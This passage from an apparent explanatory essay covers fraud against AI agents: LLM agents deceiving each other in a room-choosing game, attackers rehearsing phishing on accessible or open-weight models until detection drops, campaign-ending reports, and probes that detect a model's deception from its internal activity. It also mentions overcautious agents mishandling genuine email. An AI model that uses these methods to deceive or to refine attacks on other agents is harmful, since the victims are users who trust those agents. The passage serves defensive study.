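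Casey and colleagues then used the same models but told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying which agent it was. Six of the eight models became much more honest, and uninformed agents also began to believe honest warnings. Among games with an honest informant, the share in which at least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room fell from 88% to 0.4%. The increase in honesty is unlikely to carry over to fraud, because a criminal's model won't become honest when the victim grows suspicious. Agents might still become more willing to believe honest warnings about fraud, if they had good grounds for telling which warnings to trust.

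### Repeated attempts

All of these contests measure success per attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An agent that resists 99% of attacks would be impressive in any of these tests but could still be unsafe to trust with a bank account.

Attempts on AI agents may be far from independent. If an email fails against one agent, it will probably fail against another that runs on the same model with the same instructions, so sending 100 copies achieves much less than the formula implies. But attackers learn from their failures, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. GPT-5.4's detection rate fell from 100% to 45% within 25 rounds.

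Anyone can get access to the model behind a popular agent, so fraudsters can test attacks on it and learn from how it responds. They can't do this with a human victim, because they have no exact copy to rehearse on. If the model is open-weight, they can run these tests in private.

Defenders can limit what attackers gain from repeated attempts by ending a campaign once an attempt is reported. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt also has a 2% chance of leading to a report that ends the campaign, the attacker's chance falls to 32%. With a 10% chance of such a report, it falls to 9%, and further attempts add almost nothing. This works only if one agent's report protects the others, so an agent that archives a phishing email without reporting it gives up much of the benefit of having caught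 it.

### What only the defender can do

An attacker controls every word of an email and everything on a fake website, but not the facts outside them. A scammer can write that a shop has traded since 1973 but can't change the date its domain was registered, the real address of the user's bank, or the record of whom the user has paid before. Checking these facts raises k in the formula, and the gain remains when attackers get a better model. But the agent has to do the checking, and the ScamWorld agents that were allowed to consult other websites never did. Checking also fails if the outside source is wrong or the attacker has taken over a genuine account.

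A defender can also improve many agents at once. When a developer replaces a hosted model with one that resists a certain trick, every agent using it gains that protection, and users don't have to learn anything. Teaching millions of people to recognize the same trick takes years, and many forget. However, only agents that get the new model benefit, and a weakness in that model would spread just as quickly.

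A company that hosts models has another advantage because it can inspect the internal activity of both the attacker's model and the defender's. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that simple detectors reading a model's internal activity were very good at identifying when it was deceiving other players, even in situations unlike those used to train the detectors. The target of a scam can't inspect the sender's model, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model privately has no reason to install a detector.

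Defending agents must also handle genuine emails correctly, while a fraudster can send a thousand unsuccessful phishing emails and lose almost nothing. If users tell an overcautious agent to be less suspicious, some phishing will probably get through again.
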